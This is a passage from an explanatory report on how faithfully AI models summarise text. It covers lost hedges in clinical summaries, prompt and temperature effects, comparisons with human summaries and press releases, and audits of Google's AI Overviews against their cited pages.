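| "Opacity at the left lung base" | Condition left out | 45–50% of all pairs | 32–41% of all pairs |
| "Opacity that may represent pneumonia" | Same level of doubt | 43–46% of the rest | 56–63% of the rest |
| "Opacity, likely pneumonia" | Less doubt | 5–6% of the rest | 4–5% of the rest |
| "Pneumonia at the left lung base" | No doubt | 38–42% of the rest | 24–29% of the rest |
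| "Opacity, unclear whether pneumonia" | More doubt | 2% of the rest | 2% of the rest |

With the plain prompt, fewer than half of the statements whose condition stayed in the summary kept their original level of certainty, and about two in five became definite. (Some 8% to 10% fell into none of these categories.) Under a quarter of all the original statements reached the summary intact (the share of conditions kept multiplied by the share of those that kept their level). Many of the omissions may have been sensible, since a short handover note has to leave things out.

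The models did worse when they rewrote the documents in plain language for patients, keeping the original level of certainty in only 34% to 39% of the remaining statements. Patients are less able than doctors to recognise when a rewrite presents a tentative diagnosis as a firm one.

These figures do not measure how often hedges alone disappear, because the published results combine all five levels. If the models preserved negations better than hedges, the rate for hedges would be worse than the average. But the scoring could overstate how often hedges are lost if it relies on the same list of phrases that the program used to find the pairs. It would then miss a hedge in unusual words, such as "hints of pneumonia", and treat the statement as definite.

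Failing to recognise doubt was only part of the models' difficulty. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts and the definitions of the five levels, and it chose the right level for 78%. In its own summaries with the plain prompt, it kept the right level for only 46% of the conditions it mentioned. This fits the view that a model can understand a page well enough and still summarise it badly.

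BERTScore, a common automatic score, was a poor measure of this problem. It compares two texts using numerical representations of their words, so it can match synonyms that a simple word count would miss. With the guarded prompt, the share of statements in Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries that kept their level rose from 43% to 63%, but the summaries' BERTScore rose only from 83% to 86%.

A summary can also make its source sound more authoritative without turning doubtful statements into definite ones. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had Qwen2 7B, a small older model, summarise transcripts of Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges such as "kind of" and "I wonder" fell from about 4.6% of words to 0.9%. Formal hedges such as "it is considered that" became more frequent, and words expressing certainty became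 rarer.

The change of style seems to have made misleading videos harder to detect. When another model judged whether each video was reliable, it accepted 1 of the 64 misleading videos after reading the full transcripts, and 32 after reading the summaries. Wake and colleagues suggest that summarising removed emotional and conversational cues and made technical terms more prominent. The collection included only ten reliable videos, and one author labelled all the videos, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

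### Why prompts helped in one test and hurt in another

Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

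The guarded prompt in *Possible or Definite?* told the models to use only information from the source and not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. It improved the results for all three models, in both the summaries and the versions for patients. The share of all statements that reached the summaries intact rose from under a quarter to between 33% and 42%, but about a quarter of the statements that remained still became definite.

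The most obvious difference is that the guarded prompt names the error. An instruction to avoid "inaccuracies" does not require a model to keep the past tense or the sample size, since a generic sentence may be accurate. This explains why a vague request might not help, but not why it would make summaries worse.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more after being told not to. Their table of results gives some reason to doubt this, because the "step by step" prompt didn't mention inaccuracy, yet it raised DeepSeek's count by 22 and ChatGPT-4o's by 10. For these models, longer instructions of either kind may have led to longer summaries, with more room for a broad conclusion. Checking this would require comparing summaries of equal length.

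The guarded prompt also told the models to preserve the original level of detail, and their summaries left out fewer conditions. Hedges may have survived partly because the models were compressing less. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the instructions about detail and hedges, because the prompt added both at once.

The two studies also measured different things. "Evening walks may improve sleep" keeps its hedge and would do well in the clinical test, but Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as a generalisation because it refers to walks in general. A prompt could therefore improve results on one measure without improving the other, or while making it worse.

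Belem and colleagues tested general and specific instructions on the same texts, adding one at a time. With no extra instruction, models' paraphrases of scientific findings expressed more certainty than the originals in 26.7% of cases. Telling the models to keep the meaning lowered this to 25.8%, and also telling them not to hallucinate lowered it to 24.6%. The figure fell below 20% only after the researchers added an instruction to preserve certainty. General requests for accuracy therefore did not backfire in this test, but the specific instruction reduced overstatement more.

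The specific instruction mostly corrected the imbalance between increases and decreases in certainty, which became about equally common, but roughly 40% of the paraphrases still differed from the original. Williams likewise told models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data, yet unsupported claims were still their worst fault. Williams did not compare these instructions with a plainer prompt, so the experiment cannot show whether they helped.

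Utrecht University's statement repeats the researchers' advice to request summaries in the past tense. Doing so would lower the score on their test almost automatically, because the present tense is one of the features it counts, but it might not restore the missing details. For example, "The treatment was effective" is in the past tense but still leaves out who took it and for how long.

### Temperature

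The researchers also recommend a lower temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. If the model gives a word the score *z*, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to

e^(*z* ÷ *T*).

A low temperature makes likely words even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks the word with the highest score. Developers can usually set the temperature, but most chatbot users cannot.

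In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. But in Belem and colleagues' study, switching from ordinary random sampling to temperature 0 increased distortion of certainty by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made the text more certain. The clinical benchmark also ran every model at temperature 0, so a low temperature alone doesn't preserve hedges.

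The studies used different models and tasks, but the formula shows how both results could be right. Lowering the temperature makes a model pick its most likely option more often, whether that option keeps a qualification or removes it. For example, a model choosing whether to keep or drop "may" would always keep it at temperature 0 if it would keep it 60% of the time at temperature 1, but would always drop it at temperature 0 if it would keep it only 40% of the time.

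## Comparisons with summaries written by people

People also invent details and drop caveats when they summarise, so a model's error rate means little without the human rate on the same task. Studies that have tried to compare the two reach opposite conclusions. In 2023, one group declared summarisation research almost dead because readers preferred the models' summaries to people's. In 2026, another group found that people wrote better summaries, even though the models were much stronger than those tested in 2023. The two groups differed in whose summaries they used as the human ones and in what they asked the judges to score.

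### Highlights, opening sentences and freelancers

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, compared human and model summaries on five tasks, with 50 samples each: single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogues, computer code, and English news summarised in Chinese. They collected new texts that the models could not have seen in training. Two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs and generally preferred those by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human ones. Annotators also found 43 sentences containing hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in the human ones.

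Many of these human summaries were a weak standard. For news, the researchers followed older datasets, which treat the bullet-point highlights on a newspaper's website as a summary of the article. Google Translate produced the Chinese summaries, and a graduate student corrected them.

One popular dataset takes the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article. Any fact that the journalist gave only in that sentence then counts as unsupported. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers gave these summaries an average of 0.37 for faithfulness, where 1 would mean that every rater found every summary faithful. The newspaper highlights scored 0.84.

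The researchers then paid six freelance writers $4 an article to write proper summaries of about 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes each. The freelancers scored 0.93 for faithfulness. Instruct Davinci, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored 0.98, though on a different sample of articles. The model may have stayed faithful largely by copying, as Luhn's program did in 1958. The stretches Instruct Davinci copied averaged 12 words, compared with 2 for the freelancers.

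Six raters compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them, and preferred the model's summaries and the freelancers' equally often. But the raters barely agreed about which summary was better (0.07, where 0 is chance). They agreed more about which contained more facts (0.32). One rater, who had also written summaries for the study and paraphrased heavily, preferred the model's copied sentences 57% of the time. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports even lower agreement, 0.044, among expert raters comparing summaries by different models. An even split in preferences may therefore reflect differences in taste, and it gives little information about accuracy.

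### People who know the subject

The freelancers had no special knowledge of the news they summarised. Models have usually compared less well with people who know the subject and what their readers need, such as the writers of the medical digests that kept to the scope of the articles they summarised.

The best-known comparison is a trial by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator, in January and February 2024. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, which reproduces an account by the news site Crikey, ten ASIC employees and the model Llama2-70B summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The summaries had to pick out recommendations and any references to ASIC or further regulation. Five other employees scored them without knowing that a model had written any. Information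 Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the human summaries received 61 of 75 points and the model's received 35.

Many of the assessors' complaints were about which points the summaries included. interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good* quotes one comment that a summary opened with a minor recommendation on government procurement, which was not the focus of the submission. Other comments described factual errors, such as presenting legal professional privilege as a conflict of interest. ASIC's chair told senators that the model's output "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", although Amazon Web Services, which ran the trial, reported that some summaries were misleading.

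The result concerned one model, which was already out of date when the findings came out, though news coverage presented it as a verdict on AI in general. The team had spent only a week adjusting the model and its prompts. In October, ASIC (2024) told a parliamentary committee that it was not developing the tool further. The trial is better evidence about the task than about current models. A model has to infer from a prompt what ASIC would want from a submission, which ASIC's staff already knew.

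The gap was smaller in a later comparison, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), in which specialists judged summaries by colleagues and by three models (Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1). The experts' summaries scored slightly better overall, though not on every measure. Judges chose them as the best in 52% of responses and recognised them 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. Some judges noticed mistakes they thought no human writer would make, such as a summary that referred to itself as a systematic review.

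Experts also write summaries differently from AI models. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected more than 35,000 short notes, mostly a single sentence, that researchers had written about papers in their reference lists. Five open models then summarised the same papers' abstracts. About 46% of the words in the researchers' notes did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models' summaries. By standard readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length, the researchers' notes were slightly easier to read than the abstracts, while every model's summaries were harder.

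Four of the five models also wrote much more on average than the researcher had, although they were given the researcher's word count. Lyu and Ke's results show that experts reword the source more and use plainer language. The study did not measure faithfulness, so it does not show that experts make fewer errors, and rewording more gives a writer more chances to change the source's meaning.

### Stronger models and longer texts

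*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, between March and May 2026. The models summarised Chinese web novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, recorded conference talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. The human summaries came from existing datasets and included editors' synopses of the novels, the official summaries of the laws, and the abstracts of the papers presented in the talks.

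For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers scored six summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked them. The summaries were in random order, and the workers were not told that a person had written one of them. They ranked the human summary above each model's 66% to 90% of the time. It led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude led by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence. Automatic judges also ranked the human summaries first overall. The human summaries had a consistent lead, but the rankings alone do not show that it was not large.

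The split between qualities helps explain why this result differs from the earlier ones. A rater who gives only an overall preference may prefer a summary that reads smoothly, even if it contains less information or more mistakes. The texts also differed. The 2023 studies relied heavily on ordinary news articles, while the newer study included web novels that could exceed 100,000 Chinese characters. When automatic judges scored the summaries of scientific papers, human summaries led on faithfulness by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.57 for the longest third. Models could therefore have matched freelancers on short news in 2023 and still trailed people on long documents in 2026.

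The choice of raters may have contributed as well. To qualify, applicants had to give scores that tracked those of an expert with a doctorate in the relevant field, and only 167 of 787 did. The researchers also sent reminders whenever agreement fell below 0.70 and excluded raters who diverged too far from the others. This makes the scores more consistent, but they reflect the experts' idea of a good summary more than the varied tastes of ordinary readers. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* warns that agreement obtained through a tightly constrained procedure can be "artificial".

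People who were not professional writers also outperformed the models. The researchers had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries without AI tools, allowing up to two hours for each. These summaries beat the models' by slightly more than the original human summaries had on the same documents. For the scientific papers, for example, the lead on faithfulness grew from 0.37 to 0.45 points.

The researchers suggest that the original comparison understated the human lead because the published summaries might have been in the models' training data. But replacing the human summaries doesn't remove that advantage, since the models were still summarising documents whose published summaries might have been in that data. A simpler explanation is that the new writers had plenty of time and the same detailed instructions as the models, while the freelancers in 2023 spent at most 15 minutes on each article.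 The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of time, but a person who skims a page for five minutes may do no better than a model.

The models' results also depended on their instructions. On a smaller set of 120 documents, the human summary was judged more faithful 68% of the time when the models had detailed prompts. This rose to 74% when the prompt was a single sentence asking for a summary, which is closer to what most people type. It fell to 64% when each model checked and revised its own draft.

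In a final test, the researchers had the five models write an abstract of their unpublished paper. Each summary contained one or two errors, most of them small. Claude wrote that the study used eight linguistic measures instead of seven. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude's summaries were closest to the human ones, when its own were. The comparison with the researchers' abstract is unequal because they knew their results before they wrote it. Developers have also released newer models since the study.

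### Context that writers add on purpose

Part of the dispute is over what should count as a human error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* argues that checking summaries only against the source is unfair to people, because human writers more often add context deliberately, such as the meaning of a technical term, while models more often make things up.

The counts by Pu and colleagues allow a rough test. They report what share of the hallucinations added something to the source instead of conflicting with it, which gives these numbers of sentences:

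| Task | GPT-4, conflicting | GPT-4, added | Human, conflicting | Human, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news article | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Several news articles | 3 | 2 | 17 | 45 |
| English news in Chinese | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Dialogue | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Computer code | 6 | 3 | 5 | 41 |
| Total | 26 | 17 | 44 | 107 |

The human summaries had 3.5 times as many hallucinations as GPT-4's. If all the additions were acceptable, the ratio would fall to 1.7, and most of the remaining difference would come from the summaries of several news articles. Counting additions as hallucinations could therefore explain much of the difference, but Pu and colleagues do not report how many of the additions were true. Writers may also have drawn on articles or documents missing from the dataset, in which case the fault lies in how the dataset paired texts with summaries.

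*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested the argument more directly with four automatic methods that split summaries into claims. When these methods could use only the source, the human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the models' average (on a scale from 0 to 1) on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, which consisted of scientific papers, they scored 0.05 lower. The human summaries of these papers were news articles for the general public, which often explain the background to a study. When the methods could also search the web for evidence, the human score on this dataset rose to about the same level as on the others.

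This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the news articles were already public. A web search could return the article being tested, or a copy of it, which would then count as support. An exaggerated claim would also pass if several websites had repeated it. The four other datasets are better evidence for the human lead, because people did better there even under the rule that supposedly disadvantaged them.

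On those four datasets, the human summaries scored 0.80 to 0.85, while the models averaged 0.73 to 0.79. Taken literally, the human scores mean that the source did not support 15% to 20% of the claims in the human summaries. The automatic methods probably flagged some of those claims by mistake, so the difference between people and models is more reliable than either rate alone.

A true addition to a summary can still mislead readers about its source. In a summary of the fictional Pellworth page, a reader could mistake a helpful sentence explaining mild insomnia for the clinic's own statement. A writer can prevent this by marking the explanation as an addition, but if the scoring method accepts all true additions, doing so doesn't improve the summary's score.

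### How often press officers and journalists overstate research

Most people learn about research from press releases and news stories, whose writers work to deadlines and want readers' attention. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the original papers. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the work on press releases from 2014 and 2015.

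The researchers looked for three kinds of overstatement: giving stronger advice than the paper did, making a stronger causal claim than the paper did when the study found only a correlation, and applying results from animals or cells to people. They rated causal claims on a seven-level scale, on which "linked to cancer risk" ranks below "might increase cancer risk", and "increases cancer risk" ranks highest. Each percentage in the table covers only the texts where that kind of overstatement was possible.

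| Stronger than the paper | Press releases, 2011 | News, 2011 | Press releases, 2014–15 | News, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 36% | 51% | 55% |
| Causal claim | 33% | 39% | 27% | 49% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 47% | 21% | 33% |

Human writers therefore often make the kinds of error that the laboratory tests found in models. If a newspaper reported the Pellworth study under the headline "Evening walks help you sleep", the headline would count as an exaggerated causal claim, because the participants chose whether to walk. The 2011 press releases rarely included caveats that might have corrected such an impression.

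Most of these overstatements were already in the press releases. In 2011, 81% of news stories exaggerated a causal claim when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. The replication found 82% and 16%. If the journalists worked mainly from the press releases, the 18% and 16% are rough estimates of how often they strengthened a claim on their own. But the researchers only observed published stories, so they cannot show that the press releases caused the exaggeration.

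The figures for advice are harder to interpret. Some press officers and journalists told Bratton and colleagues that they sometimes have a duty to add advice. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, for example, a responsible writer might warn readers not to eat too much of it. This warning counts as an exaggeration in the coding if it isn't in the paper, so the figures can include cautious advice as well as hype.

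Summaries written by people can become more accurate. The share of press releases that applied animal or cell results to people fell from 36% to 21% after many British universities promised to be more open about animal research. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report a later fall in exaggerated causal claims in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*.

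These percentages are not directly comparable with the rates for models. Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarise the papers themselves, and they counted a change from past to present tense as a generalisation, whereas Sumner and colleagues did not. A fair test would give a model and a journalist the same paper and score both texts on the seven-level scale.

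## Audits of Google's AI Overviews

An audit of AI Overviews examines the product as the public uses it. Researchers run a search, save the overview that appears, and compare it with the pages it links to. The result reflects every step from the search to the placing of the links. In a laboratory test, by contrast, researchers choose the text and know exactly what the model received.

Auditors have much less control than laboratory researchers. If an overview contains an unsupported claim, they can't tell whether the model misread a page, received only part of it or relied on its training. They also have to use the ordinary search page. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University says that such products rarely offer researchers more controlled access. Auditors can't repeat a test exactly either. When Xu and colleagues repeated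 many searches on later days and got an overview both times, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%.

Auditors can test AI Overviews against Google's own claims. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google says it designed overviews to show only information supported by high-quality web results, so that they generally don't "hallucinate" as other systems might. Google promises an even higher standard for questions about health and money.

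According to documentation from November 2026, quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), the model receives short extracts from the top search results and may run related searches. It writes the response from what it found, then links to pages that support the response, so a linked page is not necessarily one the model used. Audits measure whether the links support the text, which is slightly different from whether the model summarised its sources faithfully.

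### Trending searches

Xu and colleagues took their searches from Google's public lists of trending queries in the United States. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 searches, about half of them on sport. An overview appeared for 7,583 of the searches (13.7%), but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

The researchers then used the model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to split each overview into atomic claims, about 13 on average, and compare every claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited. The model gave each of 98,020 claims one of five labels. The examples in the table come from the study.

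| Label | Share of claims | Claim in the overview | What the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at around 10:30 p.m. | That time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical length |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a director. | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
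| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. | The craft will loop around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS. | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

Xu and colleagues count "clear" and "vague" claims as supported and the other 11.0% as unsupported. The unsupported claims consist of the 4.1% of all claims that at least one cited page contradicts and the 7.0% that the retrieved text does not address.

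In the audit, "omitted" means that a claim in the overview is missing from the sources. The audit did not check whether overviews left out caveats or other information.

The line between "vague" and unsupported claims is also generous. The claim about the 2026 Oscars passed even though the page gave the time of the previous year's ceremony. If all "vague" claims counted as unsupported, the unsupported rate would rise from 11.0% to 15.4%.

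Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two cases, the model had been too lenient. It was less thorough at splitting the overviews into claims, and missed 273 facts, or about one in six, in a sample of 100 overviews. In the paper's example, an overview names four broadcasters for the American football draft, but the list of claims includes only three. Nobody checked the missed facts, though there is no particular reason to think they were less accurate than the rest.

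The study's results suggest that unsupported claims cluster in some overviews. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, about 78% of overviews with 13 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. The study found at least one in 58% of overviews, though variation in the overviews' length also affects this figure. In 2.7% of overviews, more than half the claims lacked support.

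Some claims may have been counted as unsupported only because the researchers' crawler did not read social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which supplied about 14% of the links. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is too generous under the study's own rules, which class a claim as "ambiguous" if one page supports it and another contradicts it. Applying the assumption only to the "omitted" claims gives a rate of about 6.7%.

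The cited pages supported only 48% of claims in the climate category, mainly because many of those searches asked for weather forecasts. Google took the forecasts from a live feed, and they had changed by the time the crawler read the cited pages hours or days later. In the other 18 categories, without such searches, the share of supported claims ranged from 86% to 95% and was highest for health.

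### Health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* found much worse results for health, using a different kind of question. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, its researchers submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI. For each conversation, physicians had listed points that a good answer should include and errors it should avoid. The questions were long, with a median of 31 words, and some joined several turns of a conversation. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them.

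The researchers divided the overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or bullet point with any links Google had attached to it. They could check about half of the statements (12,175) against the linked pages. Another 20.8% made factual claims without any link. The rest were headings, conversational text, or statements that the researchers set aside because they could not read all the cited pages and found no support in those they could read.

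To check the statements, the researchers used HallOumi, a small detector made by the start-up Oumi. It compared each sentence in a statement with the pages cited for that statement. A statement passed if the pages supported at least half its factual sentences, and 47.1% of the checkable statements did. One that failed, in an overview for a parent whose child had bumped their head, advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

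HallOumi was stricter than people. Human coders checked 100 statements and found support for 67, of which HallOumi recognised 51. Of the 33 that they judged unsupported, it caught 30. If *a* is the share of supported statements that a detector recognises, and *b* the share of unsupported ones that it catches, the corrected support rate is

(observed rate + *b* − 1) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1).

The corrected figure is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. Because the correction relies on only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. Only one human coded each statement, so the study does not show how often two people would have agreed.

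Readers could use the links to confirm only about 40% of all factual statements in the overviews. The 56.7% figure is higher because it leaves out factual statements without links.

The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to grade each overview against the physicians' lists. On a sample of other answers, its grades had matched physicians' grades slightly more closely than the physicians' grades matched one another. The overviews scored 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness.

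Physicians awarded accuracy points partly for correct information that an answer ought to contain, and missing content accounted for 89% of the points lost. The accuracy score therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the medical information was false. The completeness criteria cover the steps, caveats and warning signs a patient needs to know. Overviews lose completeness points partly because physicians wrote the criteria for chatbots, whose answers tend to be longer. Still, this was the only audit described here that penalised an overview for leaving out a caveat.

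For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had listed at least one specific claim to avoid because it was inaccurate or potentially harmful, and 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim. One listed claim was advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews did much better on emergencies. Of 413 responses to questions that called for urgent care, 94.9% referred the person with appropriate urgency.

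Overviews with well-supported statements did not score higher on the physicians' lists. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. Overviews without links scored about the same as those with links (40.4% and 39.2%).

One possible explanation is that the model writes mainly from what it learned in training and adds links afterwards. The researchers could not test this because they could not run the same model without its search results. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that most of the lost points were for missing content, which a check for support cannot detect.

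### Correct answers with weak links

*The New York Times* commissioned the best-known audit from Oumi. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reprints the *Times* report from April. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA set. It ran them first in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second.

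According to the newspaper, the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Readers may be unable to confirm these answers from the links.

Two of the wrong answers show that an overview can be wrong because its sources are poor or because it misreports a good source. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. Its three links were to a Facebook page with no date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Better pages might have prevented that error. Another overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member.

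Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the rise from 37% to 56% is based on only 158 questions, those for which Oumi had usable overviews and links from both rounds. The percentages are shares of all 158 overviews, including those with wrong answers. As shares of the correct answers alone, they are about 42% and 60%. A rise this large across 158 questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but those questions may not be typical of the rest.

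The larger sample from February contained 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess. Of these, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their links. The overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and the links supported 67% of them. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether the answers were correct and a newer version of HallOumi to check whether the links supported them.

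Oumi's test of support was strict. Many links in an overview open the page at a highlighted passage. Oumi compared the overview only with these passages, so a claim that was supported only elsewhere on the page counted as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Oumi did not know whether Google's model had seen more of the page. An overview also failed if any of its claims lacked support, even when the link fully supported the answer to the question.

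### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson told Ortiz that the Oumi study had "serious holes". Google objected that the study used one AI system to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and did not reflect what people search for.

The complaint about the benchmark is partly right. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a correct overview will usually count as an error, so the true accuracy in February may have been somewhat higher than 91%. Google prefers a smaller version of SimpleQA with corrected answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points, but three points would still be a sizeable part of a 9% error rate. Wrong official answers can hardly explain why links failed to support claims, because that check compared each overview with its links.

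Google's objection to AI judges applies to all three audits, but more strongly to the figures on support than to those on accuracy, because comparing a short answer with a known one is easier than deciding whether a passage supports a sentence. Oumi checked its support judge by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found few mistakes, but that sample is too small to measure rare errors reliably. A judge that was equally strict in both rounds would not by itself produce the rise from 37% to 56%, unless Gemini 3's writing was harder for it to assess.

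Google is also right that SimpleQA does not resemble ordinary searching. OpenAI included only questions that had led one of its older models to make a mistake, so the set is harder than usual. This undermines the newspaper's estimate that overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate applies the error rate for these questions to all of Google's five trillion searches a year, although many produce no overview. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, as they did for the trending queries, a 9% error rate would mean about 7 million wrong answers an hour. This figure is also rough, because neither rate comes from a representative sample of searches.

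Google could settle much of this by publishing its own results. It has reported that Gemini 3 gave wrong information 28% of the time in a test without search, and it says AI Overviews are more accurate than the model alone. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Ortiz that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

### Why the error rates differ

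The share of unsupported text was 11% in the audit of trending searches, 33% in Oumi's audit and about 43% in the health audit. The table compares the three audits' methods.

| | Trending searches | SimpleQA questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March–April 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Unit | Atomic claim | Claim, roughly a sentence | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Checked against | Full text of all cited pages | Highlighted passages | Full text of pages cited for that statement |
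| Units supported | 89% | 67% | 57% after correction |
| Overviews fully supported | 42% | 39%, counting only correct ones | – |

The audits in the first two columns tested the same model within a few weeks of each other, so a difference in model cannot explain the difference between the columns. PPC Land (2026) reports that Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews worldwide on 27 January, before both audits.

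Part of that difference arises because Oumi's audit measured errors per sentence, while the other measured them per fact. If each sentence in Oumi's audit held three independent facts, an error rate of 11% per fact would become about 30% per sentence, close to Oumi's 33%. The shares of fully supported overviews are similar (42% and 39%) only because the overviews in Oumi's sample made far fewer claims, so this similarity does not mean that the two audits agree.

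Scoring paragraphs rather than individual claims cannot explain the health audit's low support rate, because the audit leniently required support for only half of a paragraph's sentences. The topic alone doesn't explain the low rate either, since Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, though they had only 74 health overviews.

The two studies largely checked different sentences. Xu and colleagues told their model to skip advice and instructions to the reader when it listed the claims, but people who ask health questions often want advice. Their list would probably have left out the unsupported instruction to keep the injured child awake.

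The audits also had different rules about which links could support a claim. Suppose an overview about insomnia gives the 24 extra minutes of sleep from the fictional Pellworth study, with a link to a magazine article that does not mention the figure. The clinic's own page, which does, is linked further down. Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported because one of the cited pages contains it. The health researchers would count it as unsupported because a reader who clicks the link beside the claim will not find it there.

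Differences between the judges explain some of the gap but not all of it. Grok was wrong in two of 40 verdicts that passed a claim. If 5% of all the claims it passed were unsupported, the rate of unsupported claims for trending searches would rise from 11% to about 15%. At the most favourable end of the confidence interval, the rate for health questions would fall from 43% to about 31%, which would still be twice as high.

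Question difficulty seems to have had a small effect. In the health audit, HallOumi found support for 52% of statements in answers to the simplest questions and 46% for the most complex. For short questions asked in a single turn, it found support for 50%, compared with 47% overall. But even the shorter health questions differed from trending searches about sport or the Oscars, where many news pages carry the same facts.

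The audits also differed in how they handled pages they could not read. Xu and colleagues kept claims that might have had support on an unread social media page, which could make the overviews look worse. Oumi dropped any overview for which it could not find all the highlighted passages, leaving 1,609 overviews from 4,326 questions in February. The health researchers set aside 2,618 statements, none of which had support on the pages they could read. HallOumi's support rate of 47% would have been 39% if all of them were unsupported and 56% if all were supported.

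For trending searches in spring 2026, roughly one factual claim in ten had no support on any cited page the researchers could read. For long health questions in September, three to six in ten linked statements lacked support from the pages they linked to. These figures are not general error rates for AI Overviews, and they don't measure how many claims were false.

### Are the cited pages any good?

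The two academic audits seem to disagree about whether overviews cite better pages than ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using several sets of ratings by experts and the public, with Reuters scoring 1 and Facebook 0.41. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for those linked on the first page of results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, the cited pages scored slightly lower than the top five search results on four of six measures, including whether a qualified author or an institution was responsible for the page.

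Most of the disagreement disappears when both studies use the top five results for comparison. Xu and colleagues also compared the links in each overview with different portions of the results for the same search.

| Results compared | Average score of overview links | Average score of search results |
|---|---|---|
| Top result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Top three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| Top five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
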